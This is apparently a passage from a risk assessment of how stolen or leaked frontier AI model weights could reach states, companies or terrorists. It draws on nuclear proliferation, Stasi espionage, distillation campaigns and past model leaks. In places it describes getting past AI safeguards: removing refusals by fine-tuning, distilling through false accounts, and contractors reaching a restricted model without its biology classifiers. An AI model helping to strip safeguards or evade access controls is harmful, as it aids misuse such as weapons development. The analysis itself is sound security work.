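Terrorists came closer to Pakistan's nuclear expertise through two other men. Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood had designed a reactor that makes plutonium for Pakistan's bombs, and Chaudhry Abdul Majeed was an expert in nuclear fuel. Mahmood left the Atomic Energy Commission in 1999. Albright and Higgins (2002), in *Pakistani Nuclear Scientists*, say that senior officials had worried about his public calls to help other Islamic countries get bomb material. In June 2000 the two men founded a charity, Ummah Tameer-e-Nau, to work in Afghanistan.

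In August 2001 the scientists met bin Laden, his deputy Ayman al-Zawahiri and two other al-Qaeda officials in Kabul for two or three days. Bin Laden said that he had, or could get, radioactive material from an Uzbek militant group. The scientists reportedly told him that the material could not be used to make a nuclear weapon. According to the White House, Mahmood also explained what facilities a weapons programme needs. Some Pakistani officials called the talks "academic", while others said that the scientists gave detailed answers to technical questions.

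Mahmood and his son have given different accounts of his dealings with bin Laden. At first Mahmood denied any nuclear cooperation. His son then told the Associated Press that bin Laden had asked for help with a bomb and that Mahmood had refused, as CBS News' *Osama Wanted Nuke Help* reports. Years later Mahmood told Dawn that he had met bin Laden only to ask for money for a technical college. He also failed about six lie detector tests, but such tests are unreliable, and the changing story is a better reason to doubt him.

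Pakistan detained the two men in October 2001. After the Taliban lost Kabul, reporters searched the charity's offices and found papers about anthrax and drawings that seemed to show balloons spreading spores or cyanide. Pakistani officials concluded that the scientists had broken their oath of secrecy but did not charge them, reportedly because a trial would embarrass the country and might reveal nuclear secrets.

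Peter Bergen, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy, finds no evidence that al-Qaeda's nuclear efforts went beyond talk. But Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, argues that the group might have acquired or built a working device if the United States had not destroyed its Afghan sanctuary and won Pakistan's cooperation. Bergen's view fits the nuclear evidence better, because al-Qaeda had no known supply of bomb material and the scientists had none to give.

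Harmouch's warning applies more strongly to biology. She reports that a Pakistani microbiologist and a Malaysian army captain set up a laboratory for al-Qaeda and obtained anthrax strains before the invasion interrupted them. A biological project needs no rare metal, so expert advice could have taken it further than a nuclear one. The two nuclear scientists were also available for only a few days, whereas a model on the group's own computers could answer questions for months.

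### Why every known customer was a state

Bin Laden may have tried to reach Khan too. Rediff's *Al Qaeda sought N-weapons from Pak scientist* (2009) quotes a report for the US Congress that says he sent emissaries to Khan's network. Albright and Hinderstein still suspected a link in 2005, partly because Khan had visited Afghanistan. But Corera found no evidence that Khan sold to al-Qaeda or had contact with it, and Fitzpatrick found no link.

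Most of what Khan sold was useless to a terrorist group. An enrichment plant needs thousands of machines, a supply of uranium gas, a large site and years of work, and even Libya had not finished one. A lack of money explains less of why terrorist groups did not buy from him. Iran paid only about $3 million for its first designs. Aum Shinrikyo had far more than that, and one of its leaders noted in his diary that the cult would pay up to $15 million for a nuclear device.

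Khan also had reasons to prefer states as customers. Corera thinks he resented that only a few countries had nuclear weapons and wanted to change that. His European partners mainly wanted money, and governments could offer large orders and repeat business. Khan also depended on Pakistan's protection, and might have lost it by arming a group that could turn on Pakistan or provoke American retaliation.

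An official reselling a stolen model would depend on protection just as Khan did. But a model would be much more useful to a terrorist group than a centrifuge plant, so the fact that Khan had no terrorist customers is less reassuring when it comes to weights. The Tinners' warhead designs are a partial exception, because they would have made the work easier for anyone who already had bomb material, and nobody knows who else received them.

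### How well the comparison fits

Khan's customers had to build machines from the designs they bought. Iran failed at first, and the South African company could not make the P-2's delicate steel rotors. A copied model needs no manufacturing, so its seller needs far fewer partners than Khan did. Fewer people might talk, and fewer shipments might go missing.

The other large difference is how long the stolen goods keep their value. In 2003 a British inspector recognised the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant because they matched, to the millimetre, ones he had known at Urenco nearly 30 years earlier. A stolen model may lose most of its value in months, so a reseller would have to sell it much sooner than Khan, who waited 12 years.

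Someone with a stolen model could offer a copy on the first day, whereas Khan first had to get the machines working and build up a chain of suppliers. The pressure to sell quickly would also mean selling while the government was guarding the model most closely, which might deter a cautious official.

Investigators would have much less time to stop a resale of model weights than they had with Khan. The CIA took about two years to learn of his first sale, and governments took another 14 to stop him. Even two years could be longer than a model's useful life, so a private resale might do all its harm before anyone outside the deal knew about it.

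## From the intelligence service to the domestic AI industry

A government that steals a frontier model may want its own AI companies to have it. An intelligence service can run a copy for its hackers and analysts on a few servers, but selling the model to millions of customers or using it to train a better one takes large data centres and engineers who build models for a living, and few services have either. If the government ordered the theft to help its industry catch up, keeping the copy inside the service would mostly defeat that purpose.

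Sharing a stolen model with domestic AI companies could increase the risk of terrorism because many AI companies publish their models' weights. A spy has almost no reason to put a stolen model on the internet, but a company might release a model built from it as part of its normal business.

### The steps from theft to release

The transfer would probably go through six steps:

1. A company or ministry tells the service which abilities it lacks, and the service picks a developer that has them.
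2. The service delivers the weights to the company, or keeps them in its own data centre and lets the company's engineers send requests.
3. Someone removes the signs of where the model came from, such as file names and answers in which it names its maker. Williams did something similar to the code he sold to Operation Zero.
4. The engineers study the model, use it in their research or train other models on its answers.
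5. The company sells access to a model made with this help.
6. The company publishes that model's weights.

More people gain access along the way. By the fourth step, dozens of engineers may be able to copy the files. By the fifth, anyone with an account can ask the new model questions, subject to whatever safeguards the company has added, but the files are available to everyone only if someone publishes them.

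Hiding the origin also has a drawback for the service. Engineers who think a model came from a state laboratory have less reason to guard it, and they might publish a version without knowing the original was stolen.

### What East Germany gained from its spies

The best records of such transfers come from the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry. State companies sent it wish lists. In November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann of Carl Zeiss Jena, which made optics and electronics, applied for documents and samples of the 1-megabit memory chip. Informants partly met the request with several deliveries between May and September 1988, as Glitz and Meyersson (2017) describe in a working-paper version of *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*. The Stasi also opened a branch office inside Zeiss. Stasi evaluators catalogued what arrived from the West and passed it to the state enterprises and laboratories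 that might want it.

The first of those deliveries came 18 months after the application. That could be longer than a stolen model's useful life, although hackers already inside a developer's network could work much faster.

Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimated the economic value of this spying. They used a Stasi database that survived the fall of the Berlin Wall and records 189,725 items from informants, each with keywords describing its content. By matching the 2,000 most common keywords to 16 industries, they assigned 151,627 items to at least one industry. For each industry, they then compared total factor productivity, which is how much output a country gets from a given amount of labour and equipment, in East and West Germany. They tested whether East Germany caught up faster in the industries that received more stolen information relative to their size. They controlled for each industry's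 own research, measured by patents, and for how far it initially lagged behind West Germany.

The Stasi might have sent its spies to industries that were about to improve anyway, which would make espionage look more useful than it was. The working paper therefore reports two other estimates. One uses only information from informants who were already in place at the start, and the other uses what happened when informants stopped reporting. Both show somewhat larger effects than the main estimate.

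The published estimate is that without the spying, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 per cent lower. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) describes the same result as a productivity gain of about 15 per cent, worth roughly 10 billion euros a year. The 2017 version found a considerably smaller effect, so it is more certain that the spying raised productivity than by how much.

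A few high-quality items produced most of the gain, and industries close to the West German level gained most. Both findings suggest that a stolen frontier model would be valuable to China's AI industry, because it is about as high-quality an item as a spy could steal and China's best companies are not far behind. An industry much further behind would probably gain less.

East Germany is an imperfect guide to China today. The Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* points to East Germany's planned economy, the Western trade embargo and changes in how spies work, but says its lessons should still hold for countries with strong central governments. More recent evidence casts doubt on how much the thieves gain. Kao and Tadepalli's *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (2025) examines 164 publicly known cases of spying on American companies, 80 per cent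 of which benefited China. Revenue and research spending fell by about 40 per cent within five years at companies that lost secrets, but not at companies that spies had targeted without success. Yet Chinese exports in the affected industries showed no net gain over ten years.

Exports are a crude measure, since a country can use stolen technology at home or in its armed forces. But the result also fits the fact that recipients of industrial secrets often still have to learn how to use them. A copied model avoids much of this difficulty because it works as soon as someone gets it running.

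### An engine for China's airliner

China's attempt to build a jet engine shows how closely spies can serve a national project and how little stolen documents may achieve by themselves. In December 2009 the state planemaker Comac chose an engine from CFM, a joint venture between America's GE and France's Safran, for its C919 airliner. The Chinese government then asked Comac and another state company to build a domestic version, according to Computer Weekly's *Researchers reveal the cyber campaign that built China's new airliner*.

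The hacking started within about a month. US prosecutors say that officers in the Jiangsu branch of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, and hackers working for them tried to steal the engine's technology from January 2010 to May 2015. They broke into the French manufacturer and several American suppliers. Two employees at the French company's Suzhou office allegedly helped. In January 2014, one infected a company computer with malware supplied by an intelligence officer. A month later the other, who ran IT and security at the office, warned the hackers that foreign police had told the company about the malware, and they covered their tracks the same day. No court has tested these charges, which come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Intelligence Officers and Their Recruited Hackers and Insiders Conspired to Steal*. But the United States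 extradited, tried and convicted another officer from the same branch, Xu Yanjun, who had recruited employees of American aviation companies. He was sentenced to 20 years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*.

CrowdStrike, the security company that investigated the campaign, believes that state-owned companies identified the gaps in their knowledge and that the government then gave the intelligence services targets that could fill them. It infers this mainly from the timing and the indictments. Nobody has produced a written order like the one from Carl Zeiss Jena, but it is hard to explain otherwise why the hackers were interested in so many suppliers of one engine.

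CrowdStrike also thinks the theft saved years of work and perhaps billions of dollars. It notes that the Chinese engine resembles CFM's in its dimensions and fan blades, though some resemblance is to be expected because both have to power the same aircraft. China still can't replace the foreign engine. Asia News Network's *Why China is racing to develop its own commercial jet engine* cites an industry analyst who expects domestic certification in 2027 or 2028, at least 17 years after the first intrusion. Comac still depended on the CFM engine when exports of it stopped in mid-2025, and the company delivered only 15 of the 75 airliners it had originally planned for that year, as ch-aviation reports. Stolen drawings don't teach a factory how to make a turbine blade, a problem that doesn't arise with a stolen model because it doesn't have to be manufactured.

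As with APT41, some of the hacking was allegedly for private ends. Prosecutors say one of the hackers gave variants of the group's malware to a friend, who used them to attack a technology company in San Diego.

### When no intelligence service is involved

A company can also receive foreign AI secrets directly from an employee of the victim. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The files described the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train large models. While still at Google, Ding became involved with a Chinese company that offered him the job of chief technology officer, and he founded another. Prosecutors said his company planned to copy Google's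 computing platform and improve it for China's needs. Ding also applied to a Chinese government programme for recruiting talent.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. The judge found that no trial evidence connected Ding's colleagues in China to the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The theft convictions stood. Each carried up to ten years in prison, but Ding was sentenced to one day less than 12 months.

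Ding took technical documents rather than model weights, but his case shows how hard it can be to prove that a thief acted for a state. Prosecutors had Ding, the files and his business plans, and still could not establish it. An American developer that recognised its model in a Chinese release would start with much less evidence. It might be able to prove that the model was stolen but not who stole it, and a government deciding whether to retaliate would want to know both.

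### Distillation campaigns

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The six are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (also called Zhipu). According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, using false accounts and resellers that hide their customers' identities.

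The agencies said this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". As The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out, the government could have known about the campaigns without directing them, and the advisory presents no direct evidence that the state ran them.

Anthropic has published its own figures. It says it has disrupted campaigns against Claude by seven Chinese companies since February 2026, and it gives totals for five of them:

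| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Rough daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

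Anthropic competes with these companies and has lobbied against them, but it can count the traffic on its own systems. Outsiders are less able to check whether it attributed the accounts to the right companies.

China rejects the accusations. A spokesman for its embassy in Washington called the September advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The embassy had called a similar White House accusation in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that by mid-September China was also threatening countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its models. Some American companies have objected too. In July the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia published a letter, also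 signed by Meta and Microsoft, asking policymakers not to confuse a standard training method with unauthorised copying, according to Caixin's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026).

The companies that distilled Claude collected its answers but never had its weights. Their campaigns are therefore not evidence that Chinese companies have stolen a model's weights, or that they would accept stolen weights from a spy.

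They are good evidence of demand. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its requests to another group. MiniMax reportedly redirected its campaign to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. These companies already have the engineers and software to turn another model's answers into training data, so they could start using a stolen model almost immediately.

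A company that can get most of what it wants by querying a model through false accounts has less need to steal the weights. A stolen model would be most valuable where distillation fails. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against its restricted models, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Fable 5 before releasing GLM 5.3, but Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, so it switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. Fable's weights would have given Zhipu the skills that the safeguards blocked. The same is true of biology, which Anthropic also guards heavily.

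The companies might not be careful with a stolen model. Anthropic found that DeepSeek and Moonshot had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. In doing so, DeepSeek gave an American company working passwords for a Russian government database, and Moonshot gave it surveillance footage from cameras outside Chinese military sites. They would presumably be more careful with a stolen model, since it could bring sanctions on them, but a ministry that had read Anthropic's report might hesitate to give them the model.

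### Would a company publish it?

Several of these companies routinely publish their models' weights. DeepSeek released R1's in January 2025, and Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu have also published models. Free weights attract foreign customers who would not send their data to China. They also let a company with too few chips gain users without running the model for them, and they put pressure on the prices American rivals can charge. A company with an unusually good model would give up a lot by keeping it private.

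But companies that usually publish their models' weights do not publish all of them. Alibaba, for example, has published most of its Qwen family but kept some of the largest models, such as Qwen3-Max, for paying customers. A company that had received a stolen frontier model would have a particularly strong reason not to publish it, since its domestic rivals could download anything it released.

The company would also be publishing evidence against itself, because anyone could download the files, including the developer that had lost them. The legal consequences of taking American technology have often been mild or slow. In July 2026 the United States dropped a 15-year-old espionage case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned company, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. But the United States can impose trade sanctions without a conviction, and Just Security,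 an online legal journal, has published a proposal to use existing American powers in escalating steps against distillers, companies that train their models on another model's answers. Nvidia and Meta would find it much harder to defend a company that had published stolen weights than a distiller.

Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register with the internet regulator, but the checks focus on forbidden political content and were not designed to find a stolen American model. Secrecy law would be a stronger obstacle to releasing one. If the intelligence ministry classified the model, a company that published it would risk prosecution in China, and its managers would probably fear that more than anything an American court could do.

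A company is therefore very unlikely to knowingly publish stolen weights in anything like their original form. It is much more likely to publish a new model that it trained on the stolen model's answers, because that would keep the commercial benefits and remove most of the evidence.

### How the developer could recognise its model

The chance of recognition depends on what the company publishes:

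| What the company publishes | How much ability it keeps | What could give it away |
|---|---|---|
| The stolen weights, unchanged | All of it | The numbers are identical |
| The stolen weights after further training | Nearly all, perhaps with additions | The same structure and closely matching numbers |
| A new model trained on the stolen model's answers | Part of it | Similar wording and mistakes |
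| A new model that the stolen one helped to design | Whatever the company's own training achieves | Probably nothing |

Further training usually changes each weight only a little, so a developer could identify a stolen copy by comparing its weights with the original's. A thief could reorder parts of the model without changing how it behaves, but careful comparison can account for that. The developer could also try a secret passphrase, as Banerjee suggests, or test for knowledge found only in its own training data.

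Knowledge of that kind settled a case in 2024 involving Llama 3-V, a model released by a group that included Stanford students. Users noticed that it closely resembled a model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. Llama 3-V could even read characters on ancient bamboo strips, a skill the Chinese team had taught its own model using unpublished material. The students apologised and withdrew their model.

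Comparing the numbers can be less conclusive. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported that parts of a Huawei model closely matched Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with a correlation of 0.927 (1 would be a perfect match). Huawei denied building on Alibaba's model, and critics questioned the method. In both disputes the original weights were public, so outsiders could check the claim. If the original were a secret American model, only its developer could make the comparison, and it would have to ask others to trust the result or let a government laboratory inspect the weights.

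A model trained on the stolen model's answers is much harder to identify. It might call itself Claude, but so might a model distilled through false accounts or trained on enough of Claude's answers from the web. The distillation campaigns of 2026 would help hide the theft, because people would assume that the company had obtained the answers through false accounts. The new model would raise more suspicion if it had abilities previously found only in a restricted model such as Mythos 5. Even then, the company could say, perhaps truthfully, that it had made the same progress independently.

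Having the weights would also make distillation work better. The company could read the model's full reasoning, which Anthropic shows customers only in summary. It could record the probability the model assigned to every possible next word, and could ask as many questions as its computers allowed without losing an account. A model trained this way might come closer to the original than one trained on purchased answers.

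### When publication would add to the danger

A published model would help someone attempting mass killing only if it was good enough at biology or chemistry. A company building a commercial product might not train the model on those subjects, but leaving them out may not prevent misuse. Anthropic reports that in its own research, a distilled model could help with dangerous biological work even when its training answers contained little biology, because general reasoning ability carries over. Anthropic gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. It also confirms that Claude's safeguards do not carry over. Users could remove any refusals that the new owner added.

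In an April 2026 memo, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that distillers do not reproduce the full abilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). But the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reports that Moonshot claims its Kimi K3 is on a par with Fable 5. The US agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on Fable 5's answers. A company's claim about its own product is weak evidence, but the gap between a distilled model and the original may be small for some tasks.

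Chinese companies will keep distilling and publishing models whether or not a spy steals anything, so a theft adds danger mainly by making a given ability freely available sooner. Righetti estimates that a sufficiently capable AI would raise the yearly chance of a lone-attacker epidemic from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent. On that estimate, a theft that led a company to publish such an AI six months early would add about 0.4 percentage points to the total chance, or roughly 6,000 expected deaths. If ordinary distillation would have produced an equally good open model only two months later, the theft would add about 0.14 points, or 2,000 deaths.

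These figures assume that the published model can pass Righetti's tests and that attackers can use it at once. If rivals can already copy a model's abilities through false accounts, the delay would probably be short and the added danger small. The delay would be longer for a restricted model, or for biological skills that classifiers have kept distillers from copying, because the companies might have no other quick way to catch up.

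## Leaks from the AI company that involve no state

An employee, contractor, customer or outside hacker with no ties to an intelligence service could also take a copy of a model from its developer and publish or sell it. At least three models have leaked this way since 2022, and each time anyone could download the files for free.

### How three models became public

Anlatan, a small American company, runs NovelAI, a subscription service that writes stories and draws pictures. Customers used its models online without receiving the files. On 6 October 2022, three days after Anlatan launched its image generator, a hacker broke in, and the company's source code and model files soon appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board. No one has publicly identified the hacker.

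Meta, by contrast, deliberately gave outsiders the files of its LLaMA text model. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* describes how the company approved researchers one by one, in universities, governments, civil society and industry. About a week after Meta announced the model in February 2023, someone posted a torrent on 4chan, letting people download the files from one another's computers without a central server. According to Futurism, the leaker was most likely someone with early access. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* reports that a user then proposed adding the link to Meta's page for the model, to mock the application process.

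The third leak came from a customer. In late January 2024 an anonymous user put a model called "miqu-1-70b" on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Testers soon compared it with GPT-4, then the leading model. Within days Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model, VentureBeat reports. The leaked version was quantised, meaning its numbers were stored less precisely to make the files smaller. It matched or beat Mistral's best open-weight model in most tests, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*.

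### Why the companies could not get them back

Anlatan and Meta both tried to have the files removed. Hugging Face lists a takedown notice from Meta dated 6 March 2023, days after the leak. Two weeks later Meta complained to GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, about a program for downloading LLaMA. GitHub applied Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) to 403 repositories, nearly all of them copies of the original. The takedowns made LLaMA a little harder to find, but did not remove it from the computers of people who already had it.

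Anlatan was still trying to get copies of its stolen files removed almost eight weeks after the leak. A Japanese post on Hugging Face, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, reproduces Anlatan's complaint to Google about a Colab notebook that distributed the files. Colab lets people run programs on Google's computers, so some users may not have needed a good graphics card. At the end of November, Anlatan (2022) asked GitHub to remove a repository with links to the files, along with 23 copies of the repository. Anlatan had already caught the same user once.

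Mensch left a comment suggesting that the uploader "might consider attribution", but Mistral did not ask for the model's removal. The files carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help trace a leak but cannot recover the files.

LLaMA's largest version had 65 billion parameters and took up about 130 gigabytes. A home connection of 100 megabits per second can download that much in about three hours. A three-terabyte frontier model would take nearly three days, which is still far too fast for takedown notices to contain the leak.

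Takedown notices also mostly restrain people who obey the law. Researchers at Stanford University built Alpaca, an improved version of LLaMA, but held back its weights while they discussed it with Meta. As *Runaway LLaMA* points out, people with bad intentions would not show the same restraint.

### How much harm followed

The clearest harm came from a fourth model, the image generator Stable Diffusion. It reportedly leaked on 4chan in August 2022, shortly before its planned release, and users made fake pornography of celebrities with it, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*. But its developer, Stability AI, publicly released the model later that month, so the leak only let the abuse start earlier.

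Anlatan lost control of a product it was selling. It later published the weights of its oldest NovelAI anime model, probably the one that had leaked, for research and personal use. People worried that the LLaMA leak would lead to spam, scams and disinformation, but no one has publicly tied a major attack to the leaked copy. The Mistral leak caused no known harm.

This record is weak evidence of what a leak would do now. None of these models could have given much help with a biological weapon, and no one can tell from a scam email or an attack plan which model helped to write it. *Runaway LLaMA* argued in 2023 that wider access to such models did more good than harm. That was reasonable for LLaMA, but the argument does not apply to a model that its developer restricts because of what it can do in biology.

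### Has it happened since?

No leak of a frontier model's weights in 2025 or 2026 has been confirmed, although AI companies have lost source code. A hacker took source code from the music company Suno, which discovered the breach in November 2025 and said the code was mostly out of date, according to Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code*. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its programming tool Claude Code, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*. A developer could also publish weights by mistake, but several terabytes of weights are much harder to overlook than some code in a software update.

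Some time after the Claude Code leak, an anonymous user, burner22, claimed in *numbat* that a file on Hugging Face came from an unfinished Anthropic model with about 14 trillion parameters. The full model would fill 7.72 terabytes, but the page listed only the first of its 772 pieces, and nobody can run a model from one piece.

The claim remains unproven. The user noted that the codename "numbat" had appeared in the leaked code, so anyone who had read that code could have used it. A real thief might post one piece to attract buyers or frighten the developer, but a hoaxer might do the same because it takes little effort. Anthropic could settle the matter by comparing the posted numbers with its own. If the whole model were real and someone published it, it would have no refusals to remove, because developers train those in later, but it would also be less useful than a finished model.

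The lack of confirmed leaks is mildly reassuring. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each gone about four years since late 2022 without a known public leak of a leading model's weights, a total of 12 company-years. A public leak would be hard to miss, so this record is probably complete. But even if each company had a 5 per cent chance of such a leak every year, the chance of seeing none in that time would be 54 per cent. The record makes a high rate unlikely but doesn't show that the rate is close to zero, and it doesn't cover private sales.

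### Using Mythos without having it

The April 2026 leak at Anthropic's data-labelling vendors let contractors send requests to Claude Mythos Preview but did not give them its weights. The Next Web reports that the access lasted several weeks, that Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip, and that the model ran without the classifiers that block dangerous biology.

Press reports from that month probably describe the same incident. A small group in a private online forum got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), which summarises a report by Bloomberg. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's credentials. The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. A person familiar with the matter said the group used the model regularly, but not for cybersecurity.

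The group still had to find the model. Fortune (2026) reports that the group guessed its location partly from information about Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that helps train AI. A breach at one partner therefore helped outsiders get in through another, although neither partner is known to have held the weights.

For a would-be attacker, a few weeks of such access would have had some of the value of a stolen copy. The main differences are these:

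| | Access through the developer | A copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who can end it? | The developer, for everyone at once | Nobody, once copies have spread |
| Can the user remove the refusals? | Not by retraining the model | Yes, by fine-tuning |
| What happens if the user shares it? | Everyone loses it when the developer closes the route | Each recipient has a permanent copy |
| Can the developer see what users ask? | Yes, if it keeps records and checks them | No |
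| What does the user need? | An ordinary computer | Powerful AI servers |

In the last row, access has the advantage because a terrorist with a laptop could have used the contractors' key at once, whereas a copy of the weights would have been useless without the right machines. Getting a job with a vendor might have been easier still. Anthropic acknowledges that, before April 2026, someone planning an attack could probably have been hired by one of its vendors, for example to test the models for dangerous answers. Many vendors did not screen their staff well enough to stop even people seeking known biological or chemical weapons. A developer can therefore secure its weights well and still give a dangerous person useful help.

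### Why an insider might leak

People who believe that AI models should be free for everyone are the most likely to leak one. Banerjee is writing about hacktivists, who would first have to break in, but an employee with the same belief might already have access. Good open-weight models give such a person less reason to leak a model, since much of what they want is already free. Many would also hesitate to publish a model that could help make a virus. The worrying exception is someone who thinks companies exaggerate the danger to protect their profits.

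A thief who wants money would usually sell the weights, because publishing them would earn nothing. An employee looking for a buyer could meet an undercover police officer instead, as many uranium thieves did in the 1990s. Staff at leading AI companies also earn a lot, so they have much to lose. The same risk did not stop Peter Williams, who sold an exploit company's products to a Russian broker while he was running the company. Data-labelling contractors may need the money more, but their work normally gives them no access to the weights. A thief who demanded a ransom might publish the weights if the developer refused to pay.

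Someone with a grudge may care more about hurting the company than about who gets the model. Joshua Schulte gave the CIA's hacking tools to WikiLeaks after quarrelling with colleagues. He copied the files about seven months before he left, so cutting off his access on his last day would not have stopped him. Most angry employees have easier ways to take revenge, such as leaking internal emails, which are small and can be just as embarrassing. Leaking emails is also less likely to lead to a long prison sentence.

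Criminals could also blackmail or threaten an employee, as states can. They would first have to find out who has access to the weights, and the employee might go to the police. If they got the weights, they would probably sell them or demand a ransom, and the employee would have little control over what happened next.

The Mistral leak fits none of these motives well. If Mensch was right, the culprit was too enthusiastic. The forum group that used Mythos may have been mostly curious. Threats of prison work poorly on such people because they may not think they are committing a serious crime. A company is more likely to stop them by making the files hard to copy.

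### Why one publication can matter more than many sales

A seller can turn away a suspicious buyer, while someone who publishes a model gives it to everyone with suitable computers, including people they would never have chosen to help. The LLaMA leaker may have wanted to help students and hobbyists, but had no way to keep scammers from using it.

Publishing a model's weights is much more dangerous than selling them privately because so few people attempt mass killing. Suppose that each private sale had a 1 per cent chance of eventually getting a copy to someone planning such an attack. It would then take about 100 sales, on average, to reach one such person. A single publication would make the model available to all of them, and to anyone who later decided to attempt an attack. On these figures, publication would pose at least as much risk as a private sale even if it were 100 times less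 likely.

Other people also improve models once they are published. Soon after the Mistral leak, one user converted the compressed files into a format easier to develop further, and others expected to train better versions. Users ran LLaMA on a laptop within weeks. One skilled person could remove a frontier model's refusals and share the result with thousands of people who could not have removed them themselves.

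Publication has one advantage over a secret sale, because the developer finds out and can warn governments and the companies that make DNA to order. They can then prepare for people who have the model. But a warning does not take the model away from anyone, so it makes up for only part of the difference.

### What an assessor should ask

An assessment of a developer's exposure should count everyone who can read the weights, including system administrators and staff at outside data centres as well as researchers. If each person had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking the model in a given year, the yearly risk would be about 0.5 per cent with 50 people and nearly 10 per cent with 1,000. Nobody knows the true rate, and it surely varies from person to person, but the risk grows with the number of people whatever the rate is.

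The next question is whether one person could copy the files alone. Requiring a second person's approval helps only if that person checks the request and can refuse it, and it offers little protection if the system's administrators can bypass it. Anthropic requires two people to approve access to its weights, yet *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* confirms that the company still does not claim to stop sophisticated insiders.

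An assessor also needs a list of every partner that holds a copy of the weights, rather than only sending requests to the model. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks both began with outsiders who had the files. Roughly 50,000 people at Anthropic's vendors could talk to its models, and if they had all held copies, a leak would have been almost certain. Cloud companies are especially important to check because a frontier developer may run its models in several companies' data centres.

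The list should also cover old, unfinished and compressed versions. Mistral's leaked model was old and compressed, but it still impressed people who tested it. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts a three-terabyte model to 750 gigabytes. At one megabyte per second, a thief could copy the smaller version in about nine days instead of 35.

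## Could a terrorist group obtain and run a stolen model?

Few terrorist groups could steal a frontier model themselves, and states have strong reasons not to give them one. Unless someone had already published the weights, a group would probably have to buy a copy from criminals. It would have to find a seller, convince the seller it was not the police, and then get the model running.

### How terrorists and criminals work together

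The most influential theory of these dealings is a scale that Tamara Makarenko set out in *The Crime-Terror Continuum* (2004). It has organised crime at one end and terrorism at the other, and a group can move along it in either direction. UNODC's *Theoretical frameworks on the linkages between organized crime and terrorism* (2019), a teaching guide from the UN's office on drugs and crime, describes four relationships on the scale:

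- **Alliance:** the two sides cooperate, once or for years, for example to get bomb-making knowledge or use a smuggling route.
- **Operational motivations:** each side adopts the other's methods and does the work itself.
- **Convergence:** methods and motives mix until one group is both criminal and terrorist.
- **Black hole:** a weak or failed state gives such merged groups a safe haven.

A merged group would be the most worrying buyer of a stolen model. It could buy the model for fraud, as any gang might, and some of its members could use it to plan an attack.

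Partnerships between terrorist groups and organised criminals seem to be uncommon. Phillips and Schiele (2023), in *Dogs and Cats Living Together?*, searched books, official reports and newspapers for evidence of such partnerships among 395 terrorist groups between 1998 and 2005. They found it for 50 groups, about one in eight. Groups that were older, killed more people, had terrorist allies or took part in the drug trade were more likely to have criminal partners. Groups with state sponsors were also more likely to have them, which surprised the researchers. The true share is probably higher, since much of this cooperation stays secret. Police and journalists also look hardest at the deadliest groups, which may exaggerate the link between killing more people and having criminal partners.

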